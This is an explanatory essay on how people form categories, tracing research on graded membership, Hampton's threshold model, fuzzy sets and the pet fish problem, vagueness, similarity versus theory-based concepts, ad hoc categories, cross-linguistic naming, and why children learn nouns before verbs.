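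A gradual change of this kind could appear even if each speaker has a perfectly sharp limit, because the limits may vary from person to person. To test this, an experimenter has to ask the same people twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) did in *Natural categories*. They gave thirty Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. Some weeks later the students answered all the questions again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

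The thirty students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not, and they gave the same answers both times. When an item was only moderately typical of a category, as bookends are of furniture, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted their own earlier answers. Hampton reports in *Concepts as Prototypes* that people changed their minds about such items up to 25% of the time.

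The second session shows how much of the disagreement comes from wavering. Suppose 60% of a group say that chess is a sport. If they firmly believe it and the other 40% firmly deny it, nobody will answer differently next time. If everyone is undecided and says yes with probability 0.6, each person has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of giving two different answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg's results fall between these extremes. Students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other, so their disagreement came from both stable differences of opinion and wavering.

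McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries, but they had directly observed only disagreement and inconsistency, which ignorance could also produce. Ignorance can't explain all of their cases, though. Some of the difficult items, like euglena, were unfamiliar, but the students also disagreed about whether a woman is an animal, and they can't have lacked information about women.

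### Better and worse odd numbers

Many psychologists of the 1970s also took typicality as evidence that membership comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed that this inference fails. They ran Rosch's tests on four categories from earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In all eight categories, volunteers rated some members as better examples than others and were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged.

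Armstrong and colleagues asked new volunteers whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, because a defender of fuzzy boundaries could have argued that people think of oddness that way. The volunteers judged that categories like odd number were well defined, but then still gave graded ratings to their members.

This result means that neither typicality ratings nor response times can show that a boundary is fuzzy, because both vary in the same way when the boundary is exact. It doesn't affect the evidence from McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session. Although nobody who can divide by two is unsure whether 57 is odd, many people waver over whether tomatoes are fruit despite having eaten them all their lives.

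To explain their results, Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory in which a concept has a core, which determines what belongs to the category, and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly. Grey hair helps people to spot a grandmother, but what makes someone a grandmother is being the mother of a parent. The theory works well for grandmothers and odd numbers because everyone can state the core. It is less convincing for furniture, because nobody has produced a definition that settles whether bookends count. Armstrong and colleagues had doubts about the theory themselves, and argued that lists of features are too crude to describe mental categories in general.

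### A threshold that moves

Hampton's threshold model explains both typicality and membership without a separate core. The scoring rule that classified the robin, the penguin and the bat had a fixed threshold of 7.5. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) lets the threshold vary, because some people are stricter than others and the same person may be stricter at some times than at others. People can also differ in how they picture the object and in which features they think are important.

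People always say "yes" to an object that scores above every threshold they are likely to use, and "no" to one that scores below them all. For an object in between, the chance of a "yes" is the chance that the threshold is below its score. If most thresholds are near the middle of their range, this chance rises slowly as the score increases, then steeply, then slowly again, which makes an S-shaped curve.

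The exact shape of the curve matters at its ends. A cumulative normal distribution, the usual S-curve in statistics, approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. With that curve a robin would be very slightly more of a bird than a penguin, and a mountain would be furniture to some tiny degree because it is at least a physical object. Hampton therefore suggests a curve that reaches both ends. If *S* is the object's score, *L* the lowest threshold and *H* the highest, membership *M* is 0 below *L* and 1 above *H*. In between:

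M = 2 [(S − L) / (H − L)]² from L up to the midpoint

M = 1 − 2 [(H − S) / (H − L)]² from the midpoint up to H

Suppose the thresholds for "bird" run from 5.5 to 9.5, with 7.5 still in the middle. The robin scored 13 and the penguin 10, so both get a membership of 1, and the bat, with 5, gets 0. Hampton mentions the pterodactyl as a possible borderline case. It had wings, laid eggs and flew, which gives it a score of 7 and a membership of 2 × (1.5/4)² = 0.28. A creature with feathers and wings but none of the other features would score 8 and get 1 − 2 × (1.5/4)² = 0.72. (A butterfly would also score 7, although nobody hesitates over butterflies, so a realistic list would need more than five features.)

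Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership cannot have the same basis. One of their reasons was that robins are more typical birds than penguins, although both are fully birds. Another was that membership has an upper limit but typicality may not, since a more aggressive person is a more typical bully. Hampton replies that two measures can depend on one quantity without rising together. A teacher can use the same scale of excellence to rank students and to decide who passes, and two students who both pass easily may still be far apart in the ranking. This answers the logical objection, but whether people's judgments depend on a single scale is an empirical question.

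*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) tested the model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's published figures for 482 items in 17 categories. The typicality ratings from one group correlated at 0.89 with the proportion of the other group who had said "yes". The correlation was partly due to easy items, since any theory predicts that more people will accept a chair as furniture than a cucumber. But when Hampton kept only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted, and allowed for differences between categories in how people used the rating scale, the model's predictions still correlated at 0.85 with the answers. The correlation between typicality and the answers for these borderline items varied by category, and was 0.98 for birds but 0.68 for fish and animals.

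Thirty-six items were far from the curve. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, and more people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Orange juice seemed fairly typical of fruit, presumably because people associate the two, but few people counted it as a fruit. Hampton collected further ratings and attributed the exceptions to unfamiliarity with some items, to such associations, and to differences between how a thing looks and what it is underneath. Appearance affected typicality ratings more than decisions about membership. The two judgments therefore draw on somewhat different information, even though they mostly agree.

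The S-curve is also consistent with the view that concepts have hidden cores. People who don't know the definition of furniture may sensibly guess from typicality. They would then say "yes" more often to more typical items, as the threshold model predicts. Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish between these explanations, so several psychologists asked people what kind of doubt they had.

### Unsure, or sure that it is partial

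In *Concepts and Natural Language*, Hampton describes a 2004 experiment by Estes. People judged whether an item was a clear member of a category, a partial member or a clear non-member, then rated their confidence on a ten-point scale. Someone who thinks a tomato must be either a fruit or not, but doesn't know which, should report low confidence, while someone who thinks it is partly a fruit can call it a partial member with high confidence.

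People chose "partial" more often for artefacts such as clothing, furniture, ships and weapons than for biological categories, and they were also more confident in their answers about artefacts. Yet within each type, the items that got the most "partial" answers also had the lowest confidence ratings, so people did not fully separate partial membership from doubt.

Kalish had found a similar contrast in 1995 by asking whether, when two zoo visitors disagree about what an animal is, one of them must be mistaken or both could be right. People were more inclined to think that there was a fact of the matter for biological categories and that it was a matter of opinion for artefacts, although a substantial minority allowed for differences of opinion even about animals. In 2004, Hampton asked people who had called an item "intermediate" to give a reason. Their answers divided evenly between ignorance,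 ambiguity, and uncertainty about whether to take the category in a broad or a narrow sense. They cited ignorance mainly for biological categories.

These studies make it unlikely that all borderline cases have one explanation. Many people believe that furniture has no clear boundary, while many believe that fruit and fish do have boundaries but don't know where they are. Either belief could be wrong. As Hampton points out, people can think they don't know the exact criterion for a category when no such criterion exists.

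### Fuzzy sets and the striped apple

If membership does come in degrees, reasoning about it needs a logic that allows for degrees. Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer and computer scientist, proposed one in 1965. In ordinary set theory an object is either in a set or not, written as 1 or 0. In a fuzzy set its membership can have any value from 0 to 1. A tomato might belong to the fruits to degree 0.6, and "a tomato is a fruit" would then be 0.6 true.

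Zadeh also needed rules for "and", "or" and "not" that give the usual answers when every value is 0 or 1. His minimum rule gives "p and q" the lower of the two values, though he also proposed a product rule, which multiplies them. For "or" he took the higher value, and for "not p" he subtracted the value of p from 1. The approach had some early success in a 1977 study, described by Hampton, in which Gregg Oden asked people how true they found pairs of unrelated statements, such as that a penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit. A fuzzy rule for "and" predicted the answers from people's ratings of the separate statements.

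Osherson and Smith attacked the approach in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981). They pointed out that an apple covered in stripes is a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple. Zadeh's two rules for "and" take either the lower of two values or their product. Neither rule allows this case, because the values lie between 0 and 1, so the result can't be higher than the value for "apple". The first column below shows the example with invented values for typicality, and the second uses values for membership.

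| | Typicality | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.3 | 1 |
| Striped thing | 0.9 | 1 |
| Striped apple, minimum rule | 0.3 | 1 |
| Striped apple, product rule | 0.27 | 1 |
| Striped apple, intuitive answer | Nearly 1 | 1 |

The counterexample rules out using fuzzy sets to represent typicality, as psychologists had been doing, but it is not evidence against fuzzy sets as a theory of membership. A striped apple looks odd but is still entirely an apple, so both rules give the right answer in the second column.

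Osherson and Smith had another objection that does apply to membership. Suppose "a tomato is a fruit" is true to degree 0.5. Then "a tomato is not a fruit" is also true to degree 0.5, and the minimum rule makes "a tomato is a fruit and not a fruit" half true, although it looks like a contradiction. "A tomato is either a fruit or not a fruit" also comes out half true, although it looks certain. The same problem arises if John and James are exactly the same height and both tall to degree 0.5. "John is tall and James is not" comes out half true, but it should be false, because their heights give no reason to call only one of them tall.

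The threshold model avoids these results if each judgment uses one threshold. On any occasion the tomato's score is either above the threshold or below it, so a person will not both accept and reject it, and two men of the same height will both count as tall or both not. Degrees appear only when we add up many judgments. Hampton acknowledges that a single judgment in this model doesn't show whether the case was close, although people can usually tell a borderline case from a clear one.

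He also doubts that "a fruit and not a fruit" always strikes people as a contradiction. Someone who says that chess both is and isn't a sport might mean that world championships are sport and a quiet game with the children is not. They might also mean that chess is competitive but involves no physical exertion, or that it is a sport only in a broad sense. The sentence makes sense on these readings because the speaker is making two different claims. Each claim could be simply true, so the sentence is weak support for half-truths.

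### Pet fish

Osherson and Smith's best-known example has the same structure as the striped apple. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but a good example of a pet fish. Hampton argues that fuzzy logic fails here because it works only with numbers and ignores the content of the concepts. Typical pets are furry and live at home, while typical fish are scaly and live in the wild. A pet fish is scaly like a fish and lives at home like a pet, and guppies fit this description well.

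According to Hampton, people combine two concepts by merging their lists of features into a composite prototype. When features conflict, they keep one and drop the other. An object may therefore match the composite better than it matches either original concept, which explains why a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. Surprisingly, an object could also pass the threshold for the combination after failing the one for part of it. People would then accept something as an A that is a B while denying that it is an A.

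Hampton tested this in 1997 with examples such as castles, phone boxes and tents. Six separate groups judged which items were buildings, dwellings, buildings that are dwellings, dwellings that are buildings, buildings that are not dwellings, and dwellings that are not buildings. Every building that is a dwelling is a building, so people should not accept a tent as a "building that is a dwelling" more often than they accept it as a building. But people frequently accepted items into a combined category more often than logic permits.

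An earlier experiment found an even clearer case with "or". None of the participants considered mushrooms fruit, and 60% considered them vegetables, but 100% accepted them as "fruits or vegetables". So at least 40% were not using "or" as logicians do. Hampton suggests that people merge the two concepts into something like "greengroceries", dropping the features on which fruit and vegetables differ. If so, the participants reasoned well enough, but about a different category from the one the experimenter had in mind.

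That excuse is harder to make for a 2006 study by Jönsson and Hampton. People tended to agree that all sofas have backrests but to disagree that all uncomfortable handmade sofas have them, although the first statement implies the second. Many still rated the first as more true when they saw the two side by side. An uncomfortable handmade sofa is less typical, so people seem less willing to assume that it has a typical sofa's features.

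In 1996, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew a more radical conclusion from the pet fish example. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) reports that they argued concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts must be compositional and prototypes often aren't. A concept is compositional if its content depends only on its parts and how they are put together. This is the natural explanation for how people can understand an unlimited number of new phrases. But the prototype of a pet fish does not follow from the prototypes of a pet and a fish. Some complex concepts may not have a prototype at all. For example, it is hard to imagine a typical example of something that is not a cat.

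The composite model does not fully answer this argument. In the model, one of two conflicting features wins, but nothing in the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" determines that a pet fish has scales but does not live in the ocean. People know this because they have seen aquariums or can work out that a fish would not survive out of water. This supports Fodor and Lepore's claim that prototypes don't compose by themselves. Their other premise, that concepts must compose, is more open to dispute. Hampton's experiments show that people's judgments about combined categories only roughly follow from the parts, so a theory in which concepts compose exactly would have to explain the deviations separately.

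A defender of strict composition could reasonably explain them as errors in applying concepts, because people can also combine ideas without prototypes. For example, anyone can see that every snorl is a snorl without knowing what a snorl is. Osherson and Smith proposed in 1982 that cores account for logical combination and prototypes only for typicality. Like the dual theory of Armstrong and colleagues, this works best where a core is easy to find. For many everyday nouns, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that people use prototypes to classify things and can also follow logical form, but that neither ability alone explains how they understand a new phrase.

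### Theories of vagueness

Philosophers discuss borderline cases through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and attributed to the ancient philosopher Eubulides. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap. Yet if we keep removing grains, we eventually have no sand left, so it must have stopped being a heap at some point. Theories of vagueness explain this in different ways, and they also differ on why the students could not decide about bookends.

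According to the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, but nobody knows what that number is. On this view, bookends are either furniture or not, and the students changed their answers because they were guessing. Hampton compares this to asking people to rank rivers by length. They would also disagree and contradict themselves, although every river has a definite length. Bonini and colleagues found some support for the theory in 1999. The lowest height people would call "tall" was greater than the highest they would call "not tall", and the same gap appeared for "above average", which has an exact boundary that people don't know.

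The similarity between the two gaps shows that ignorance can produce this pattern, but not that it does so for "tall". Hampton objects that nothing explains how "tall" could have become attached to one precise height. It is also unclear whether Scots and New Zealanders would share a single boundary. If they did, one community might be systematically misusing its own word. If each had its own boundary, we could ask the same question about ever smaller groups until every speaker had a private one.

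Supervaluationists hold that the meaning of "tall" leaves some cases open. We can make the word precise in many acceptable ways, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. "He is tall or he is not tall" is therefore true even for a borderline man, because every precise version puts him on one side or the other. For the same reason, "he is tall and not tall" is always false. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee showed in 1995 how to derive degrees of truth from this theory, using the proportion of precise versions on which a sentence is true. If acceptable boundaries for "tall" lie evenly between 170 and 180 cm, a man of 172 cm counts as tall on a fifth of them, so he is tall to degree 0.2.

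This calculation depends on an order among the cases. If a man of 172 cm is tall, so is one of 175 cm. People respect such orders when they can see them. In an experiment with pairs of colours between blue and purple, they violated the order only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But there is no single measurement for ranking tomatoes, avocados, pumpkins and olives as fruit, although people accept the first two more readily than the others. Hampton argues that only similarity could provide the ranking, and if so, supervaluationists need the same scale as the threshold model. They also have to specify where the open region begins and ends, and those limits look just as vague as the original boundary.

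Degree theorists hold that bookends are furniture to some intermediate degree, and that the proportion of people who say "yes" gives a rough estimate of that degree. Osherson and Smith asked what could justify a value of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton replies that someone could have raised the same objection about temperature before there were thermometers. The comparison shows that a lack of precise measurements doesn't prove there is nothing to measure. However, readings from different thermometers are similar enough to suggest that they depend on one property of the object, while the proportion of people who call bookends furniture might reflect only differences between speakers.

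In Hampton's own explanation, people sense vagueness because they know there is no firm consensus about how to use a word. Someone deciding whether to call a tomato a fruit considers how readily other people would, but those people are also unsure and trying to follow common usage. That usage consists of everyone's uncertain attempts to follow it, so on this view there is no correct answer for them to be ignorant of. An epistemicist can still reply that all those attempts together fix an exact boundary, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. No pattern of answers about bookends could rule that out.

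## Is similarity enough, or do concepts also depend on theories and purposes?

Hampton's threshold model, like the prototype and exemplar models, needs a list of features and a weight for each one. In most of the experiments, researchers supplied the features. Outside those experiments, people have to work out which features matter. Critics of the cluster account argue that people do this using their beliefs about causes and their current purposes, and that similarity can't provide either.

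### Any two things are alike in some way

In a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we can't judge how similar things are by counting the properties they share if we include every property. He treated a property as the class of things that have it. In a world that contains only a robin, a sparrow and a teapot, any two of them belong together to two classes, one with just those two and one with all three. The robin therefore shares as many properties with the teapot as with the sparrow.

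In a world of *n* things, any two of them share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out of a shared class. With ten things, every pair shares 2⁸ = 256 classes, so by this count no pair is more similar than any other. Quine (1969) made the related complaint that defining similarity by shared properties still leaves us to decide what counts as a property.

Goodman pointed out that a property's importance depends on who is comparing and why. Similarity would therefore still depend on people's purposes even if we counted only important properties and ignored ones nobody cares about, such as being either a robin or a teapot. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about where they are going. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, describes a 1988 experiment in which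 people judged grey to be more like white than black when they thought about hair, but more like black when they thought about clouds.

Goodman's count refutes only a definition of similarity that ignores who is judging. People don't consider every logically possible class, and their senses make some features much easier to notice than others. But this doesn't settle how much each feature counts, since the pilot and the bystander see the same suitcases and judge them differently. Goodman also claimed that "similar" adds nothing once we say in what respect, because "similar in being red" just means that both things are red. This is true of a single property but less convincing for games, where different pairs share different features, so no single respect could replace their overall similarity.

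### Concepts as small theories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin developed these worries into a rival account of concepts in 1985. They argued that things may seem similar partly because we have already put them in the same category. On their view, a concept includes beliefs about why features go together, and people choose the category that best explains what they see. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. We conclude that the guest is drunk because that would explain the jump, although people don't list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

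Such beliefs also help people to understand phrases. Lupyan notes that a chocolate cake contains chocolate, but a birthday cake isn't made of birthdays. To understand "birthday cake", people need to know how cakes and birthdays are related, as well as the features of each.

In *Concepts in human adults*, Hampton reports more direct evidence from Daniel Heussen, who asked students to explain facts such as why axes are dangerous. They often cited another feature, for example that axes are sharp. Heussen then asked people to rate how satisfying many such explanations were. The best predictor of the ratings was how much people thought the feature being explained depended on the feature cited, with a standardised weight of 0.48. How often the two features occur together did not predict the ratings. People therefore know more about axes than which features tend to occur together. However, the experiment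 was about explaining features, and someone may recognise an axe without considering why it is dangerous.

The word "theory" also overstates what most people know. Frank Keil and his colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand complicated artefacts. Drivers know that a car needs fuel, but few can explain how the fuel makes it move.

### When category and similarity come apart

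If people classify things by similarity, they should put an object in whichever category it resembles more. Lance Rips tested this in 1989 by asking people to imagine a round object about three inches across, larger than a quarter (the American coin) but smaller than a pizza. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that pizzas can vary in size but quarters don't.

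This is a problem for a rule that picks the nearest prototype, but not for every cluster model. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches across with a standard deviation of 4, and quarters average 0.96 inches with a standard deviation of 0.01. The object is then 2.25 standard deviations from the average pizza and 204 from the average quarter, so a model that accounts for how much each category varies will classify it as a pizza. The more flexible prototype models that Battleday and colleagues fitted to photographs account for these differences in variability. The result is also fragile. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, judgments of similarity and category diverged only if participants had to think aloud.

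In another of Rips's experiments, people read about a bird that came to look like an insect after toxic contamination. They rated it as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton, Estes and Simmons repeated this study in 2007 and found that students disagreed. When students judged both typicality and membership, as in the original, 17 said the creature was still the same kind of thing and 12 said it was not. When other students judged only membership, 8 said it was the same kind of thing and 19 said it had changed.

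Rips's participants may therefore have separated the two judgments partly because he asked for both at once. But the replication doesn't show that people judge by appearance. Hampton and his colleagues think that most of the students assumed such a drastic change must have affected the animal's insides. If so, they were also reasoning about hidden causes but reached the opposite conclusion.

Keil told children similar stories about animals. Shea (2024) reports in *Concepts* that children said an animal born a skunk was still a skunk after it came to look and behave like a cat. In Keil's experiments, five-year-olds often accepted that an operation had turned one animal into another, but most nine- and ten-year-olds did not. Even the older children agreed that someone could turn a coffee pot into a bird feeder.

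A cluster theorist can fairly reply that parentage and internal organs are features too, and that older children give them more weight. But this doesn't explain where the weights come from. Few children have seen a skunk's organs or its parents, so they can't have learned that these features matter by counting how often they occur with the category. They must have learned it from what adults say or from more general beliefs about animals.

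### Essences, and what words refer to

In 1989, Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed psychological essentialism, the idea that people believe something hidden inside a thing makes it the kind of thing it is. People needn't have any idea what this essence is, because the concept can contain an empty slot for it. The proposal could be true even if skunks have no essence, because it is about what people believe.

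Kalish found that when two zoo visitors disagree about an animal, people expect there to be a correct answer, which fits this account. Simmons and Hampton confirmed the finding in 2006, and also found that people who expected a correct answer tended to believe that category membership is all or nothing. But few participants would change an answer because an expert disagreed, and their willingness to do so was unrelated to either belief. When Nick Braisby asked in 2001 whether a genetically modified salmon was still a salmon, people deferred to biologists but also, to a lesser extent, to shoppers. Shoppers know nothing special about a salmon's insides, so Hampton suspects that this deference has more to do with social conformity than with essences.

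The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1973 that what a word refers to depends on more than what its speakers have in mind. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and drinking glasses is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. Before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet would have had the same beliefs about "water" and the same prototype of it. Putnam concluded that their words still referred to different substances, because what "water" applies to depends partly on the stuff around the speaker.

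Tyler Burge uses a related argument to explain how speakers can be wrong about what their own words mean. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, because "arthritis" refers to inflammation of the joints even when this person uses it. If the word applied to whatever matched the speaker's own idea of arthritis, this person would be right.

Shea leaves room for both Putnam and Rosch by separating concepts from conceptions. A concept refers to something in the world, while a conception is the information a person has about that thing, including prototypes, remembered examples and beliefs about causes. The prototype helps people recognise water but does not determine what counts as water. On this reading, the typicality experiments provide a lot of evidence about conceptions but little about reference.

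Putnam's argument works best for substances and species, which have an inner structure that scientists can discover. It works less well for categories like furniture, which have no such structure. Even with plants, speakers don't always follow the experts. A green bean grows from the ovary of a flower and contains seeds, which makes it a fruit to a botanist, but other people still call it a vegetable.

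### Categories made for a purpose

Some categories have neither a common inner structure nor a cluster of shared features. Barsalou's *Ad hoc categories* (1983) gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. The dog has much more in common with mammals outside the category than with the stereo. People form ad hoc categories like this one to achieve a goal, and would rarely think of them otherwise.

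To find out whether such categories have better and worse members, Barsalou gave people a short story for context, the name of a category and six items. The categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". Participants picked out the members, then ranked all six items by how well they fitted the category. Barsalou found that typicality varied as much as it does in ordinary categories such as fruit and furniture. His other experiments showed that people's memory for ad hoc categories is much less well organised than their memory for ordinary ones, which suggests that people construct ad hoc categories when they need them.

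In 1985, Barsalou investigated what makes something a good example of a category. He compared common categories with goal-derived ones, which include both ad hoc categories and those people use regularly, such as foods to eat on a diet. Family resemblance, the measure Rosch and Mervis had used, predicted typicality in common categories but not in goal-derived ones. In goal-derived categories, the best examples were those closest to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the goal. For diet foods, the ideal is zero calories, which hardly any food has.

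Suppose a dieter eats celery with 10 calories per serving, apples with 80, yoghurt with 110 and chicken with 160 (the figures are invented). Celery is the best example of a diet food because dieters want as few calories as possible. If typicality meant closeness to the average, which is 90 calories, apples would be the best example.

In an overview also titled *Ad Hoc Categories* (2026), Barsalou reports that later researchers found that ideals affect typicality in consumer and social categories as well. Ideals even affect typicality in common categories, although family resemblance matters too. More nutritious vegetables, for instance, seem more typical. In goal-derived categories, typicality also rises with how often people have encountered something as a member of the category.

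Barsalou thinks people form these categories differently from categories such as birds, which they learn from examples. Someone in Glasgow planning a holiday might start with the idea of a place to visit, add that it must be reachable by train, and prefer a journey with few stops. The resulting category might contain Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris, and the traveller didn't need to see any examples first.

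These findings show that a category can have typical and untypical members even when it matches no cluster in the world, so typicality is weaker evidence of such a cluster than Rosch's results had suggested. Similarity may still explain the rankings, because Barsalou's 1983 model assumes that people compare each item with their concept of the category. In a similarity space, the best example of a diet food is at the low end of the calorie dimension, not in the middle of the group. But the dieter's goal determines which dimension matters and which end is better. The answer to Goodman's question about who is comparing, and why, therefore depends on that goal and not on similarity alone.

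Some goal-derived categories, such as Barsalou's examples of "food", "buyer" and "payment", have their own words because people need them so often. De Benedetto (2024) argues that several important theoretical concepts in science are goal-derived, and some psychologists treat emotions in a similar way.

### How far the world supplies the clusters

If the world supplied all our categories, different languages should have words for the same ones. Colour is a useful test because the spectrum has no gaps like the one between birds and fish. Languages differ greatly in how they divide it, with some having only a few basic colour words and others more than ten.

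Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues argued in 2018 that these vocabularies are all efficient solutions to one problem. A speaker wants to tell a listener about a colour, and a larger vocabulary gives the listener a better idea of which colour it is, but is more complex. Suppose there are eight equally common colours. With a word for each, hearing a word provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information and identifies the colour exactly. With two words that cover four colours each, it provides 1 bit and leaves four possibilities. An efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

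complexity − β × accuracy

Both terms are measured in bits, and β sets how much weight accuracy gets. The best vocabulary has a few broad words when β is low, and more words with narrower meanings as β rises. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this theory with colour names from English and 110 languages of non-industrial societies. The languages differed in complexity, but nearly all came close to the greatest accuracy possible at their level of complexity. The theory also predicted that colour categories have graded boundaries, as they do in use.

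Colour categories therefore differ between languages, but not arbitrarily. An efficient vocabulary groups colours that look alike, so that a listener who guesses the wrong colour within a group is only slightly wrong. The calculation takes the space of perceived colours as given, so it explains how languages divide that space but not how people come to have it.

People can also see similarities that their words do not reflect. Lupyan describes a 1999 study by Barbara Malt and colleagues in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped containers differently by name, but those differences did not predict how they sorted them by similarity. Yet words can change how children generalise. When researchers told two-and-a-half-year-olds that a typical bird lived in a nest, the children often assumed that a similar-looking stegosaurus did too, but that a dodo did not. When the researchers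 called the animals by their category names, the children were more likely to go by category than by looks.

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues made a broader comparison, of 35 languages, in their 2023 study *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer assigns to words based on the words around them, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They computed one set from Wikipedia articles in each language and another from 38,500 English essays by learners with those native languages. Because the essays were all in English, the researchers could use them to compare the groups without translating any words.

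Lewis and colleagues checked, for each of 595 pairs of languages, whether words that were close together in one were also close in the other. They did this separately for words in the same cluster, such as "earth" and "sun", and for words in different clusters, such as one from astronomy and one from religion. Distances were more similar across languages within clusters than between them, with correlations higher by an average of 0.058 in the essays and 0.038 in Wikipedia. They were also more similar for concrete words than for abstract ones, and languages spoken near each other tended to be more alike.

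The differences in correlation are small but consistent across languages. They fit Rosch's claim that features in the world come in correlated groups, which speakers of any language can notice. But embeddings reflect what people write about as well as what they find similar. Words for family and food may be closer in one language because its speakers often write about family meals. The Wikipedia comparison also relied on machine translation to match words.

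### Richer prototypes and their rivals

Hampton accepts that a plain list of features is too simple. A car has a motor, needs fuel and propels itself, but these facts are connected. He imagines a vehicle with a clockwork motor that drives only the windscreen wipers, fuel that heats the passengers, and sails that pull it along. It has the listed features, or something close to them, but would be a very strange car. He proposes that a prototype is a schema, which records how features depend on one another. The schema still counts as a prototype because it summarises typical members and does not specify how closely an object must match it.

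A schema also explains why some features matter more than others. Washing machines are usually white, but we can imagine a yellow one without changing anything else, whereas one without a drum would need a new design. Hampton points to a 2004 neural network by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland that learned simple facts, such as that a robin can sing. It learned which features were central from how they varied together, without explicit beliefs about causes. Some of what looks like theory may therefore come from learning correlations in more detail than early prototype models did.

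Adding causal knowledge makes the prototype account more accurate but harder to test. If a schema can contain any belief that affects how people classify things, "similarity to the schema" could describe almost any decision after the fact. Researchers can get a clear prediction from Hampton's version only if they measure the schema before asking people to classify anything.

Edouard Machery argued in 2009 that "concept" covers several kinds of thing with too little in common for one theory to explain them all, and that psychology would do better without the word. People use prototypes on some occasions, and exemplars or causal beliefs on others. Hampton himself reports that when people decided whether unfamiliar plants were fruits or vegetables, a model that compared the plants with particular known fruits and vegetables predicted their answers best.

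Laurence and Margolis had proposed a less drastic option in 1999, in which a concept is a mental symbol with no internal structure, linked to several kinds of information. Shea also prefers to keep concepts and accept that they give access to varied information. The advantage of this approach over Machery's is that it explains how someone who recognises a skunk by its stripes and then reasons about its parents can be thinking about the same animal throughout. It does not predict which information the person will use first, so the experiments on prototypes, exemplars and causes remain just as necessary.

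The philosopher Agustín Vicente describes a different kind of cluster, based on what a word means from one use to the next. In *Clusters*, he argues that each word draws on a set of simpler concepts, most of which recur in most of its uses. For example, "school" can mean a building in "the school has a leaking roof" and an institution in "the school changed its rules", but both uses involve a place or organisation where people teach. The meanings overlap even though no definition fits every use.

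The overlap resembles Wittgenstein's family resemblance, but Vicente's components are abstract concepts such as cause, place and goal, unlike the features that Rosch's volunteers listed. Some of the evidence for them comes from grammar. We can load bricks into a van or load a van with bricks. We can also fill a van with bricks, but we can't "fill bricks into" it. Steven Pinker, whose analysis Vicente uses, explains that "load" describes both how the bricks move and how the van changes, while "fill" describes only the change in the van. A list of what typical vans or bricks look like would not explain this. Vicente admits that it is hard to say which concepts are basic, and until someone settles that, it will also be hard to tell whether two uses of a word share a component.

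## How do categories of actions differ from categories of objects?

An action unfolds over time, so no single moment contains all of it. Someone looking at a robin can see its feathers, wings and beak at once, but a photograph of a person with one foot in front of the other could show a walk, a limp or the start of a kick.

Actions also relate several participants. Giving involves a giver, a recipient and a gift, and swapping the giver and the recipient makes it a different event. Wellwood (2026) notes that experiments suggest people's concept of giving relates all three, although many linguists treat "give" as describing only the event and leave the participants to the rest of the sentence. In *The Development of Relational Category Knowledge*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner calls robbery a relational category because its meaning consists of relations among its parts. Two robberies can involve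 quite different people, places and goods.

We can sort the same actions in several ways. Suppose Anna wipes a table after dinner, Ben pours bleach into a bath, and Carl wipes a door handle to remove his fingerprints. Anna and Carl belong together if we sort by manner, because both are wiping. All three belong together by result, because each gets something clean. If we sort by intention, Carl belongs with someone who burns incriminating letters.

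### Why children learn nouns first

In *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs*, Gentner (1982) proposed two reasons why children's first words are mainly nouns. One is that objects and animals already stand out from their surroundings, so a child who hears "rabbit" has an obvious candidate for what the word means. The other is that languages have more freedom in how they divide up relations than in how they divide up objects, so a child who sees an event clearly still has to learn which parts of it a verb in their language includes.

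English speakers usually put the manner of a movement in the verb and its direction in a preposition, as in "the bottle is floating into the cave". Spanish speakers put the direction in the verb and may leave out the manner or add it at the end, as in "the bottle enters the cave floating". Melissa Bowerman and Soonja Choi found that English speakers put a ring "on" a finger and a cassette "in" its case, while Korean speakers use one verb for both, because both fit tightly.

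Gentner argued that word frequency doesn't explain why children learn nouns before verbs. Adults use a small number of verbs over and over, but a large number of nouns a few times each, so a child hears a typical verb more often than a typical noun. If repetition decided which words children learned first, they would start with verbs.

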